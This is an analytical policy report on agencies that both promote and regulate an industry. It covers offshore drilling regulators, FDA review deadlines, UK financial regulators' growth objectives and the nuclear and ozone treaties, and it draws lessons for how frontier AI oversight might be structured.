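The Minerals Management Service sold drilling rights in American waters, collected the government's revenue from oil and gas, and regulated the safety of the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed BP's Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Two years earlier an inspector general had found that the agency's employees accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with industry staff, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026).

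Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced the agency's break-up about a month after the explosion, while oil was still flowing. He said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A new revenue office opened in October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety. In 2023, the Interior Department moved safety oversight of offshore wind from the leasing bureau to the safety bureau to clarify their roles, as Schuler (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*.

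In April 2026 the department announced that it would combine the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection stays separate, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026), so the merger reverses only part of the 2010 reform. But it reunites the two jobs that most resemble a dual mandate, opening areas for drilling and policing the drilling.

The department said the merger would reduce duplication and improve coordination. It promised "no regulatory rollbacks" and no disruption to enforcement, according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*. The offshore industry's trade association argued that having two overlapping agencies administer one law can cause delays and inconsistencies. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called the merger "yet another handout to the oil industry". Senior Democrats asked for an investigation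 in July, Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. Five days later, the department had completed the merger, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*.

Congress had recently required 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades, and the combined agency must arrange them. Its safety rules have not changed, but a manager who is behind schedule on a lease sale may now also supervise the people whose objections could delay it.

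### What Carrigan found in 144 agencies

In *Structured to Fail*, the doctoral thesis that preceded his book, Carrigan (2012) tested the usual explanation of such failures against a much larger group of agencies. He used scores from President George W. Bush's budget office, which graded almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He took the part of each grade that measured whether a programme had achieved its goals, matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies, and calculated an average for each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes.

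He called an agency a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. He also used a survey of federal employees to find how many strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
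| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Does both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Agencies that did both scored 24% lower than pure regulators and 15% lower than agencies that didn't regulate at all. The gap remained at about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for funding and either the agency's political leaning or its parent department. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Most other combinations of programmes, such as grants alongside other work, showed no significant effect.

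These results support the critics of dual mandates, but another comparison doesn't fit their explanation. If regulators neglect safety to please industry, their regulatory programmes should do worse than their other programmes. In the multiple-purpose agencies, the two did about equally well, averaging 49.0 for regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the others. Combining jobs seems to have been bad for both, much as the model of several masters predicts. Some agencies could still have neglected regulation while others neglected their other programmes, since these differences would cancel out in the averages.

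Unclear goals explained part of the gap. Agencies whose staff understood how their work related to the agency's goals tended to score higher, and multiple-purpose regulators had fewer staff who understood this. But the gap remained large and statistically significant when Carrigan allowed for this difference.

His category is much broader than a dual mandate. It includes any regulator that also has another job, such as funding research, even if it does not promote the industry it regulates. Governments also chose which agencies to give mixed jobs, and they may have chosen some because their fields are unusually complicated. In that case, the low score would partly reflect the difficulty of the work.

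The scores have weaknesses. The White House was grading its own programmes, and it gave higher marks to agencies with a more conservative reputation, so Carrigan allowed for political leaning. A review from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, points out that a regulator could also score well while efficiently damaging an industry. The main weakness is that the scores measure whether agencies met their goals in ordinary years, not how likely they were to fail to prevent a disaster such as a rig explosion.

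### Whether conflicting goals caused the oil spill

Carrigan's history of the Minerals Management Service is more useful for that question because he separates two conflicts that Salazar had combined, one between safety and collecting revenue and the other between safety and leasing.

He finds little evidence that collecting revenue weakened safety regulation. The revenue staff were mostly accountants and auditors in Colorado, while most of the offshore staff were engineers and scientists in Louisiana, and the two groups' computer systems were not fully linked. If the agency had sacrificed safety to raise money, its revenue side should have performed better than its offshore side. Instead, for most of the agency's history, Congress and government auditors criticised the revenue side, while the offshore side won awards. The revenue office once misplaced, for almost a year, a request to review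 payments owed to Native American landowners.

The agency could keep some of the rent that companies paid on their leases, and critics also argued that this gave it a financial reason to be lenient. But the rent came only from leases that weren't yet producing oil, so an agency trying to maximise it would have been slow to approve drilling. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

Leasing is a better candidate because the same offshore division assessed how much oil an area held, leased it and regulated what happened there, so its goals could easily conflict. Some of the agency's scientists complained that managers gave their environmental warnings too little weight. Carrigan accepts that the structure made neglect of safety possible, but asks why officials favoured drilling when they could in principle have settled a conflict either way.

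His answer is political pressure. From the mid-1990s, presidents and Congress wanted more domestic oil, and polls showed growing public support for it. In the agency's last 15 years, Congress stopped holding hearings on offshore regulation and put most of the agency's budget increases into leasing and oil exploration. In 2006 it ordered the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Shortly before the explosion, President Obama said oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on the spill, similarly argues that the agency approved BP's drilling quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf expected it to.

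A separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians, and it might have hired the same people, who would have kept their friendships in the industry. One employee in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana told investigators that almost all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies, and that some had been friends with industry staff all their lives.

Carrigan is more persuasive about revenue than about leasing. Political pressure and a dual mandate can reinforce each other, because a Congress that wants more drilling can get it more quietly when one manager controls both leasing and safety. If a separate safety bureau objects, the dispute is more likely to reach the secretary or the press. Carrigan acknowledges that separation could help if it protects officials from pressure, but he doubts it would have made much difference when almost everyone in power wanted more oil.

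### Only failures get inquiries

The four histories above have a selection problem. Governments investigate regulators after disasters, so the evidence about dual mandates comes mostly from agencies that failed, rather than from those that held conflicting duties for decades without a disaster.

Suppose a country has 40 regulators with a dual mandate and 10 whose only purpose is safety. Each has a 10% chance of a major disaster in any decade, so the mandate makes no difference. On average, four disasters a decade will involve dual-mandate regulators and one will involve a safety-only regulator. A newspaper reader will notice that 80% of the regulators that failed had conflicting duties, which is the same as the share among all regulators.

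Inquiries can also find a conflict of interest more easily once they know the outcome. After an explosion, a friendly meeting between a regulator and a company looks like collusion, even if it had seemed like useful cooperation before. Carrigan's study of 144 agencies avoids this problem because the budget office graded them whether or not they had failed, though the grades did not measure disasters.

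Selection also makes reforms look better than they are. The separate offshore bureaus lasted less than 15 years, without another spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. If such a spill had a 1 in 30 chance each year, the chance of avoiding one for 15 years would be about 60% even if splitting the agency had achieved nothing. At the same risk, the merged agency would have about a 71% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so a decade without a disaster would be poor evidence that the merger was safe.

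Smaller, more frequent events would make a better test. Researchers could compare inspections, near misses, injuries and how often managers overrule their safety staff, before and after a split or merger. The 2026 merger offers a chance to do this if the new agency keeps publishing comparable figures.

### When to split an agency

Carrigan's distinction between goals and tasks helps explain why splitting an agency works better in some places than in others. Two goals can conflict while the everyday tasks behind them depend on each other. Selling more leases conflicts with preventing spills, but the geologist who maps an oil field for a lease sale learns about rock pressure, which the safety engineer needs to know about. In the multitask model, combining their jobs would make each easier, though the agency's leaders would still have to choose between the goals.

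The United States had already tried splitting offshore oil and gas management between two agencies before 1982, which duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. The government created the Minerals Management Service largely to solve these problems and to give revenue collection more attention than it had received from a scientific agency. Even in 2010, the Interior Department warned that the new leasing and safety bureaus would need to coordinate closely. The reasons it gave for merging them in 2026 were therefore real, though it may have had others.

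The case for separating regulation from promotion is strongest where the two jobs share little information and promotion brings visible rewards. Subsidising chips for start-ups and testing whether a model can help make a pathogen need different staff, so a government would lose little by separating them. Testing models and advising hospitals or banks on which to use are much more closely related, because the advisers need to know the weaknesses the testers find. A government could put those two jobs in one body but give the head of testing a fixed term, a protected budget and the right to publish results without permission from whoever promotes adoption.

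Splitting promotion from regulation does much less to reduce regulators' dependence on the industry for knowledge. AI testers rely on developers for access to unreleased models and often for an explanation of how they work, and under the White House accord companies choose their own outside auditors. An AI safety agency with no duty to promote anything could still approve a product on the word of its maker's employees, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. To avoid that, it would need enough of its own engineers to repeat the most important tests, and a legal right to see whatever the company's staff had found.

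## Regulators told to weigh speed and competitiveness

A milder alternative to a dual mandate is to keep safety as the regulator's main duty and add an economic aim, such as a deadline for decisions or a duty to consider competitiveness. Medicines and financial regulators have both worked this way, and researchers have measured the results especially closely for medicines.

### A clock for drug reviewers

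The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. In the two decades before 1992, it had no deadlines for these decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) recall in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that critics complained less about the drugs the FDA rejected than about how long it took to approve the others.

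The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the FDA, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees when they submitted drugs, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA would aim to decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for other drugs, reduced to 10 after 1997. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA sets out its goals in a "commitment letter", according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*.

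The Act didn't lower the safety standard for drugs, and the FDA could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence. But a missed deadline is obvious immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Missing too many deadlines also put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. In terms of the multitask model, the Act raised the reward for the task that was easier to measure.

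*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products approved between 1980 and 2022, finds that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012.

The deadlines also changed when approvals happened. Carpenter and colleagues calculated the chance that the FDA would approve a pending drug in a given month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Drugs submitted before the Act showed no such peak. A drug that had missed its deadline could no longer count towards the annual goal, so the FDA had less reason to hurry.

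### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known test of this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They looked for bad outcomes once patients were taking the drugs, such as a withdrawal for safety reasons or a new black-box warning, the most serious warning a drug's label can carry.

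The FDA found mistakes in the study's data. Carpenter admitted them and published corrected figures, but he said the FDA's records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. The corrected figures show that 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

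Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If disputes over approval dates moved four of the 13 to the other group, the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to about four.

The 2012 study used a larger sample, 337 drugs, and controlled for the disease each drug treated, its novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The FDA and companies also issued more safety alerts about these drugs. Companies were somewhat more likely to stop selling a dose or form of them, but that difference could have been due to chance.

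In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the pattern). When they corrected both problems, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had challenged the 2008 study, so both sides had a position to defend.

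*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third of them had a safety event after approval. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events. The 95% confidence interval was 1.19 to 3.05, so the effect could be small but is unlikely to be zero. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as drugs with longer reviews.

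Fast reviews were associated with better safety records, and last-minute approvals with worse ones. Fast reviews probably have a good record because easy cases finish early. A drug with troubling trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. This could also explain some of the bad record of last-minute approvals, so the deadline itself may not have caused all of it.

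Carpenter and colleagues partly address the possibility that difficulty alone was to blame. They also compared last-minute approvals with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed, which should have had similar problems if difficulty were the only cause. They report that the results support their main finding. They took evidence from the FDA's advisory committees to suggest that time pressure cut short the last stage of review, when officials settle the warnings on a label and plan how to manage a drug's risks. A reviewer who has already decided that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms may still need three more weeks to work out which patients should avoid it.

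There is fairly good evidence that deadlines made some decisions worse, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The studies of last-minute approvals don't show whether patients would have been better off without the Act.

### Lives gained by speed and lost to one drug

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to answer that larger question in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They used sales figures, review times and withdrawals to estimate the economic gain from earlier access to drugs, which they found was equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. For the harm, they blamed the Act for every drug approved under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that none of these drugs had helped anyone. Even with these assumptions, the loss was at most about 56,000 life-years.

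Their result depends heavily on how many people were harmed by Vioxx, an arthritis drug. Merck sold Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues used reports that doctors, companies and patients had sent to the FDA to estimate 1,349 deaths. But most people who suffer a side effect never report it, and the FDA warns against using these reports to estimate how often side effects occur.

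David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead compared the medical records of Californian patients who took Vioxx with those of patients who took similar painkillers. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal, as they assumed, between 38,720 and 61,600 people died. Philipson and colleagues estimated that 16.2 years of life were lost with each death, which gives the last row of the table.

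| Effect | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gained from faster access to all drugs | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Lost to all withdrawn drugs, using reports to the FDA | At most about 56,000 |
| Lost to Vioxx alone, using patient records | 627,000 to 998,000 |

On these figures, the harm from a single drug could outweigh the entire gain from faster review. But another FDA official, Sandra Kweder, dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. The FDA might well also have approved Vioxx without the Act, only later. If a slower review had delayed the drug by one year, and Merck had still withdrawn it in 2004, patients would have avoided roughly a fifth of the harm, or about 125,000 to 200,000 life-years. That is close enough to the estimated gain that the net effect could be positive or negative.

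Carpenter and Philipson can nevertheless both be right, because they measured different things. In a hypothetical example, deadlines bring 100 drugs to patients a year sooner, and each drug saves 2,000 life-years in that year, or 200,000 in total. The FDA approves 40 of the drugs just before a deadline, and 15% of those prove unsafe instead of 5%, so four more unsafe drugs are approved. If each causes the loss of 5,000 life-years, the total loss is 20,000. The deadlines have made the FDA's decisions worse, but the public is still 180,000 life-years better off. If one of the four is a drug like Vioxx and causes the loss of 600,000 life-years, the public is much worse off. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines could bring a net benefit.

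The Act also combined fees and deadlines, which a government could separate. The fees paid for additional reviewers, which should allow faster reviews at the same quality. The deadlines put pressure on reviewers to complete any unfinished reviews. A regulator could keep the fees and extend the deadline whenever a serious safety question comes up late. The FDA started to apply its deadlines less strictly in spring 2008.

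Better monitoring after approval would reduce the damage from mistakes. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies of drugs already on sale, change their labels and actively look for harm. A review of 560 drugs found that the overall time to a first safety action didn't change, though some actions came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Legal powers alone may not be enough to find problems sooner.

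### Light supervision before 2008

Britain has given its financial regulators first a weak economic duty and then a stronger one. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and markets. Its objectives included maintaining confidence in the financial system and protecting consumers. The law also required it to have regard to Britain's competitive position, but didn't make promoting the industry an objective. The FSA had to consider competitiveness but could decide that something else was more important.

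In practice, the FSA supervised banks lightly. It relied heavily on their own managers to judge risks and paid more attention to whether a bank had proper procedures than to whether its business was sound. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, the first run on a large British bank in well over a century. A year later the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland, which eventually took £45.5 billion of public money.

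In its 2011 report on that failure, the FSA acknowledged sustained political pressure to keep supervision light and protect London's competitive position. Tony Blair, then prime minister, had publicly complained in 2005 that respectable companies found the FSA hugely inhibiting. Competitiveness was only part of the cause, because the FSA also shared the widespread belief that markets would mostly correct themselves, and countries with different laws had banking crises too. But the case shows that ranking an economic aim low in law gives little protection when ministers want it to matter more.

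### How the secondary objective works

After the crisis, Parliament replaced the FSA with two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) makes sure banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and the integrity of markets, and promotes competition. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave both regulators a secondary objective to support Britain's international competitiveness and its growth in the medium to long term. This objective has applied since August 2023 (Freshfields, 2025).

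A secondary objective is a duty that a regulator must pursue only as far as its primary objective allows, so the PRA can't lawfully let a bank become unsound to increase lending. A secondary objective still ranks above a matter the regulator only has to consider, because the regulator must advance the objective where reasonably possible.

The law doesn't specify how much safety is enough, so this ranking is less strict than it looks. Suppose the PRA is choosing between three rules on how much capital a bank must have, where capital means shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

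| Capital rule | Chance that the bank fails within ten years | New lending |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | £50 billion |
| Moderate | 2% | £60 billion |
| Loose | 5% | £70 billion |

If the primary duty means making the bank as safe as possible, the PRA must choose the strict rule, and the secondary objective makes no difference. If it means keeping the chance of failure at 2% or lower, the strict and moderate rules both qualify, and the secondary objective favours the moderate one. If ministers then persuade the PRA that 5% is acceptable, it can choose the loose rule, though the legal ranking of the two objectives is the same in all three cases.

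The ranking therefore works best when someone sets the acceptable level of risk openly and in advance. Otherwise, a regulator can gradually lower its standard for adequate safety while sincerely reporting that safety still comes first.

### What has changed since 2023

The regulators have relaxed several rules. In October 2023 they removed an inherited European Union cap on bankers' bonuses. They argued that the cap had led banks to raise fixed salaries, which are harder to cut in a bad year, so removing it could make banks safer as well as more competitive. Ministers had announced the change a year earlier, so the secondary objective can't have had much influence on it.

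The FCA's new stock exchange listing rules, from July 2024, are a clearer trade-off. They let companies make more decisions without a shareholder vote, and the FCA said openly that they would allow more risk in return for growth. In January 2025 the PRA postponed the last part of the international rules on bank capital by a year, to January 2027, because it was unclear when the United States would adopt them. It also cited competitiveness and growth. In July 2025 ministers proposed cutting the time limit for deciding on a complete application from a new financial firm from six months to four. If regulators respond as the FDA did, approvals will bunch just before the new limit, and the firms approved then will deserve particular scrutiny.

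Parliament's main complaint has been that the regulators changed too little. In June 2025, the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee reported that risk aversion, uncertainty and inefficiency were holding back the competitiveness and growth objective, according to Lewis Silkin's *Parliament committee says financial regulators are too risk averse* (2025). HFW's *House of Lords report on the regulators' secondary international competitiveness and growth* notes that the committee traced this caution partly to the repercussions of the financial crisis. The committee asked both regulators to change their culture throughout their organisations and to take a more tailored, proportionate approach, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Lords Committee report growing pains clarity and culture change required* (2025).

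The committee did accept that the objective had made the regulators consider the wider effects of their actions, according to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords committee publishes report on barriers to growth and competitiveness* (2025). That October, it welcomed the government's first steps but formally challenged the Treasury's reply to its report. Baroness Noakes, the committee's new chair, introduced the report for debate in the Lords in March 2026, according to Hansard's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026).

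The committee set out to judge progress on supporting growth, so its report covers whether the regulators were too cautious in much more depth than whether the objective had made finance less safe. Its findings could mean that the regulators' primary duty still restrains them, or that they have had too little time to change. Three years without a banking crisis would not show which is true, because banks had looked safe for years before 2007.

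Measures that worsen before a bank fails would be better evidence. These include its capital, the quality of its loans and its results in stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession. If these measures worsened at British banks after 2023 but not at similar banks elsewhere, the secondary objective would be one plausible cause.

Ministers have pressed regulators to support growth more than the statute requires. In November 2024 Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said that regulation after the financial crisis had gone too far in trying to eliminate risk. In January 2025 the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies, because it wanted more focus on growth. The government did not need to change the law to do this, and the heads of the financial regulators could infer that they might be replaced for the same reason.

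### A duty to consider growth

Most other British regulators have a weaker duty. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires them to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth, and to act only when necessary and proportionately. This growth duty took effect in 2017 and covers dozens of bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive and the data protection regulator. In 2024 the government extended it to the regulators of communications, energy and water. According to official guidance, the duty doesn't override a regulator's existing responsibilities to protect people.

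A factory inspector who finds an unguarded machine must still require the factory to make it safe. But if fitting a guard within two days would protect the workers as well as shutting the whole line for a week, the duty is a reason to choose the guard.

There is little evidence on whether the duty has changed much, because an inspector can consider growth and then do what she would have done anyway. Regulators' annual reports on their help for business can't settle the question. A better evaluation would compare inspections, enforcement and accidents before and after 2024 at regulators that became subject to the duty that year and at those already covered. Even then, it would be hard to separate the duty's effect from that of ministers' much stronger demands for growth, which began at about the same time.

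Britain leaves most uses of AI to existing regulators, so the growth duty already applies to much of its AI supervision. It does not apply in the same way to frontier model testing, because the AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers.

### What AI regulation has and lacks

Few bodies that deal with frontier AI have aims ranked by law. The EU's AI Act lists the uptake of AI, protection from harm and support for innovation among its purposes without putting protection first. The American testing centre's mixed remit comes from a commerce secretary's statement, not a statute. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a useful precedent. It gives the data protection regulator a principal objective of protecting personal data and public trust, and requires it to consider innovation and competition. A similar clause for frontier AI would help only if a regulator also had to publish the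 level of risk it would accept.

Safety outcomes are harder to measure for AI than for medicines. Researchers could dispute the FDA deadlines because they had data on hundreds of approved drugs, with dated decisions and a public record of warnings and withdrawals. Frontier developers release far fewer models, and a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until somebody uses it. AI is closer to banking, where regulators watch for warning signs because they can't wait until there have been enough disasters to study. Test results could provide such signs for AI if testers published them and used the same methods over time.

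Outside testers of AI models also face deadlines. Under voluntary agreements, the developer, rather than a legislature, sets the deadline by choosing the launch date. Publishing how many days testers had would let researchers check whether models with shorter tests have more serious faults after release. A rule letting testers delay a launch if they find something serious in the last week would deal with the problem that Carpenter and colleagues identified at the FDA.

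Pressure from ministers is already strong. The White House sidelined the American centre without Congress changing the law. The British institute's status would make it easy for a future government to do the same. The FSA's experience suggests that a statute would help but would not be enough.

Monitoring after release has improved most. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that make frontier developers report serious incidents. Like the reporting of drug side effects, these systems will miss whatever people fail to notice or choose not to report. Correcting a mistake can also be harder than with medicines. Merck could stop selling Vioxx, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded. The case for releasing quickly and fixing problems later is therefore much weaker for open models.

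## How nuclear and ozone treaties joined safety to development

Governments rarely ask their regulators to pursue inclusion as well as safety, so the better evidence on combining the two comes from treaties, which poorer countries can refuse to sign. In two treaty systems, developing countries accepted limits on a dangerous technology and asked for technology or money in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 restricts nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both tie aid to safety duties, an approach called issue linkage, but they do so in very different ways.

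### Inspections in exchange for nuclear technology

Under Article III of the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, known as safeguards, to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material from power stations or laboratories to bombs. Under Article IV, every party keeps the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and countries able to help others develop it promise to do so, particularly in developing countries. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament, so technology was only part of what other countries got in return.

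The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, opened in 1957, before the treaty existed. Its statute, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. This dual mandate creates less conflict than those of national nuclear regulators did, because IAEA inspectors look for missing material and don't decide whether a reactor may open. Thorough inspections therefore don't delay civilian projects such as cancer clinics.

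The two tasks do compete for money. Inspections, rich countries' main priority, have assured funding, at least on paper, because members must pay into the regular budget that funds them. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023) lists five other programmes in that budget, including one that pays the staff who manage development projects, which the agency calls technical cooperation. The projects themselves, poor countries' main priority, depend mostly on voluntary contributions.

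Developing countries have complained about this for decades. In a budget debate, the G77 (2009), a coalition of developing countries, said that the "delicate balance" between the agency's tasks had already suffered because some areas had grown without matching increases in others. When the agency's external auditor suggested that the threat of nuclear terrorism justified assured funding for nuclear safety and security, the group replied that technical cooperation needed it more.

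An American diplomatic cable on WikiLeaks (2009) lists what seem to be the group's terms that year. It would accept a "minor increase" for safety and security if members also considered two requests. One was to tie the technical cooperation fund to increases in the regular budget. The other concerned "shielding", an arrangement from the 1970s that lets developing countries pay a lower share of inspection costs. A speaker for the IAEA, discussing a proposed budget, conceded that the group would be right to ask why it was paying for safeguards without getting money for its own priorities.

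An invented example shows how such demands can affect inspections. Suppose inspectors need another €10 million, and developing countries will agree only if technical cooperation gets the same increase, bringing the total to €20 million. If rich members will pay at most €12 million, each task gets €6 million, leaving inspectors €4 million short. But the agency usually sets its budget by consensus, so if developing countries would otherwise have blocked any increase, inspectors have €6 million more than they would have had without the deal.

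### Who held down the inspection budget

The IAEA's budgets for inspections and technical cooperation projects each grew by about half between 2009 and 2026. In 2009 inspections received roughly €115 million from the regular budget, and the target for voluntary contributions to technical cooperation was $85 million, or about €61 million. For 2026, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists €171.4 million for inspections and €92.1 million for core project funding. Prices in the euro area rose by around 40% over the same period, so most of the growth reflects inflation.

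Other contributions bring funding for technical cooperation projects to €129.1 million in 2026, and the staff who manage them cost another €31.1 million. The total of about €160 million is close to what inspections receive, so developing countries have something near the balance they wanted, provided the voluntary money arrives. In September 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres was still asking members for predictable contributions to the projects, according to WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026).

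Demands for balance may have slowed the growth of inspections, but rich countries' limits on budgets slowed it more. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) describes how a group of mostly Western contributors began insisting in the 1980s that UN bodies' budgets rise no faster than inflation, and later opposed even increases to match inflation. When members negotiated the 2010 budget, the United States would have accepted growth of more than 8%, while Canada, France, Germany and Britain wanted almost none. World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal* reports that they settled on 2.7%. CNS (2013), an American research centre on non-proliferation, notes that rich donors have also resisted moving technical cooperation into the regular budget.

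Members are still holding down the agency's spending. They cut €51 million over two years from its proposed 2026–27 budget, which would only have kept up with inflation. Voluntary payments can't fully make up the difference, because the agency doesn't use them for inspectors' salaries, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*. That policy makes it harder for a donor to influence whom the inspectors visit, but it leaves inspections dependent on the budget that members keep frozen.

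Late payments then caused a financial crisis unrelated to development aid. In June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, according to a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (EEAS, 2026). Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the regular budget and have increasingly paid late. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind.

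The shielding dispute is nearly over. Members have been phasing out the discount since 2006, and the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows that the last group still receiving it pays 88% of its normal rate. Thirty-two members, most of them richer, cover the shortfall. Developing countries now pay nearly their full share of inspection costs, so they have a stronger reason to oppose increases than they did in the 1970s.

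### Whether the bargain won acceptance

Inspections have spread to almost every country. In 2022 the agency drew conclusions about nuclear material in 188 countries with safeguards agreements in force. Aid is only one possible reason countries accept inspections. A country may also accept them so that its neighbours will too, or because a powerful ally insists. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the NPT in the 1990s after major political changes at home, and increased technical cooperation explains none of the three decisions well.

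The link between aid and inspections is also loose. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, but as IAEA members they can receive the agency's technical help without accepting the treaty's full inspections. This help can even work against the treaty's purpose. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries that already wanted weapons may have been keener to ask for such assistance, which would explain part of the pattern.

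The promise of technology probably helped leaders of developing countries defend the NPT at home by letting them present it as more than a list of prohibitions. But that promise doesn't guarantee inspectors access once a government is in dispute with them. In September 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspectors had done only one check on the ground in Iran in more than six months, at the Bushehr power station in June (Dünya, *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*, 2026). War had forced them out, and neither a larger inspection budget nor more technical cooperation would have kept them there.

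### Ten extra years, and someone else to pay

The Montreal Protocol began by restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The treaty gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals a ten-year grace period. Rich countries had to stop producing and importing CFCs by 1996, with a few exemptions, while developing countries had until 2010.

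China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, despite the offer of extra time. Both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators, and their factories could eventually have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere. They wanted rich countries, which had caused most of the damage, to pay for the switch. In 1990 governments agreed to create a Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

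That sequence is better evidence for issue linkage than anything in the nuclear case, because the two countries had said what they wanted and joined soon after getting it. But the treaty also banned trade in CFCs with non-members, so staying out was becoming more costly anyway. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The Multilateral Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs a country takes on to comply with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the new process saves it $500,000 on chemicals, the incremental cost is $1.5 million. The factory gets help with the switch but no general subsidy for making refrigerators. Its customers can keep buying cheap refrigerators without harming the ozone layer.

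The budgets that the Multilateral Fund lists for 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2 billion. This total overstates what donors gave, because money left unspent in one period can be counted again in the next. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) and the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, list new contributions separately for recent periods.

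| Period | Total budget | New contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $540 million | $475 million |
| 2024–2026 | $965 million | $526 million |
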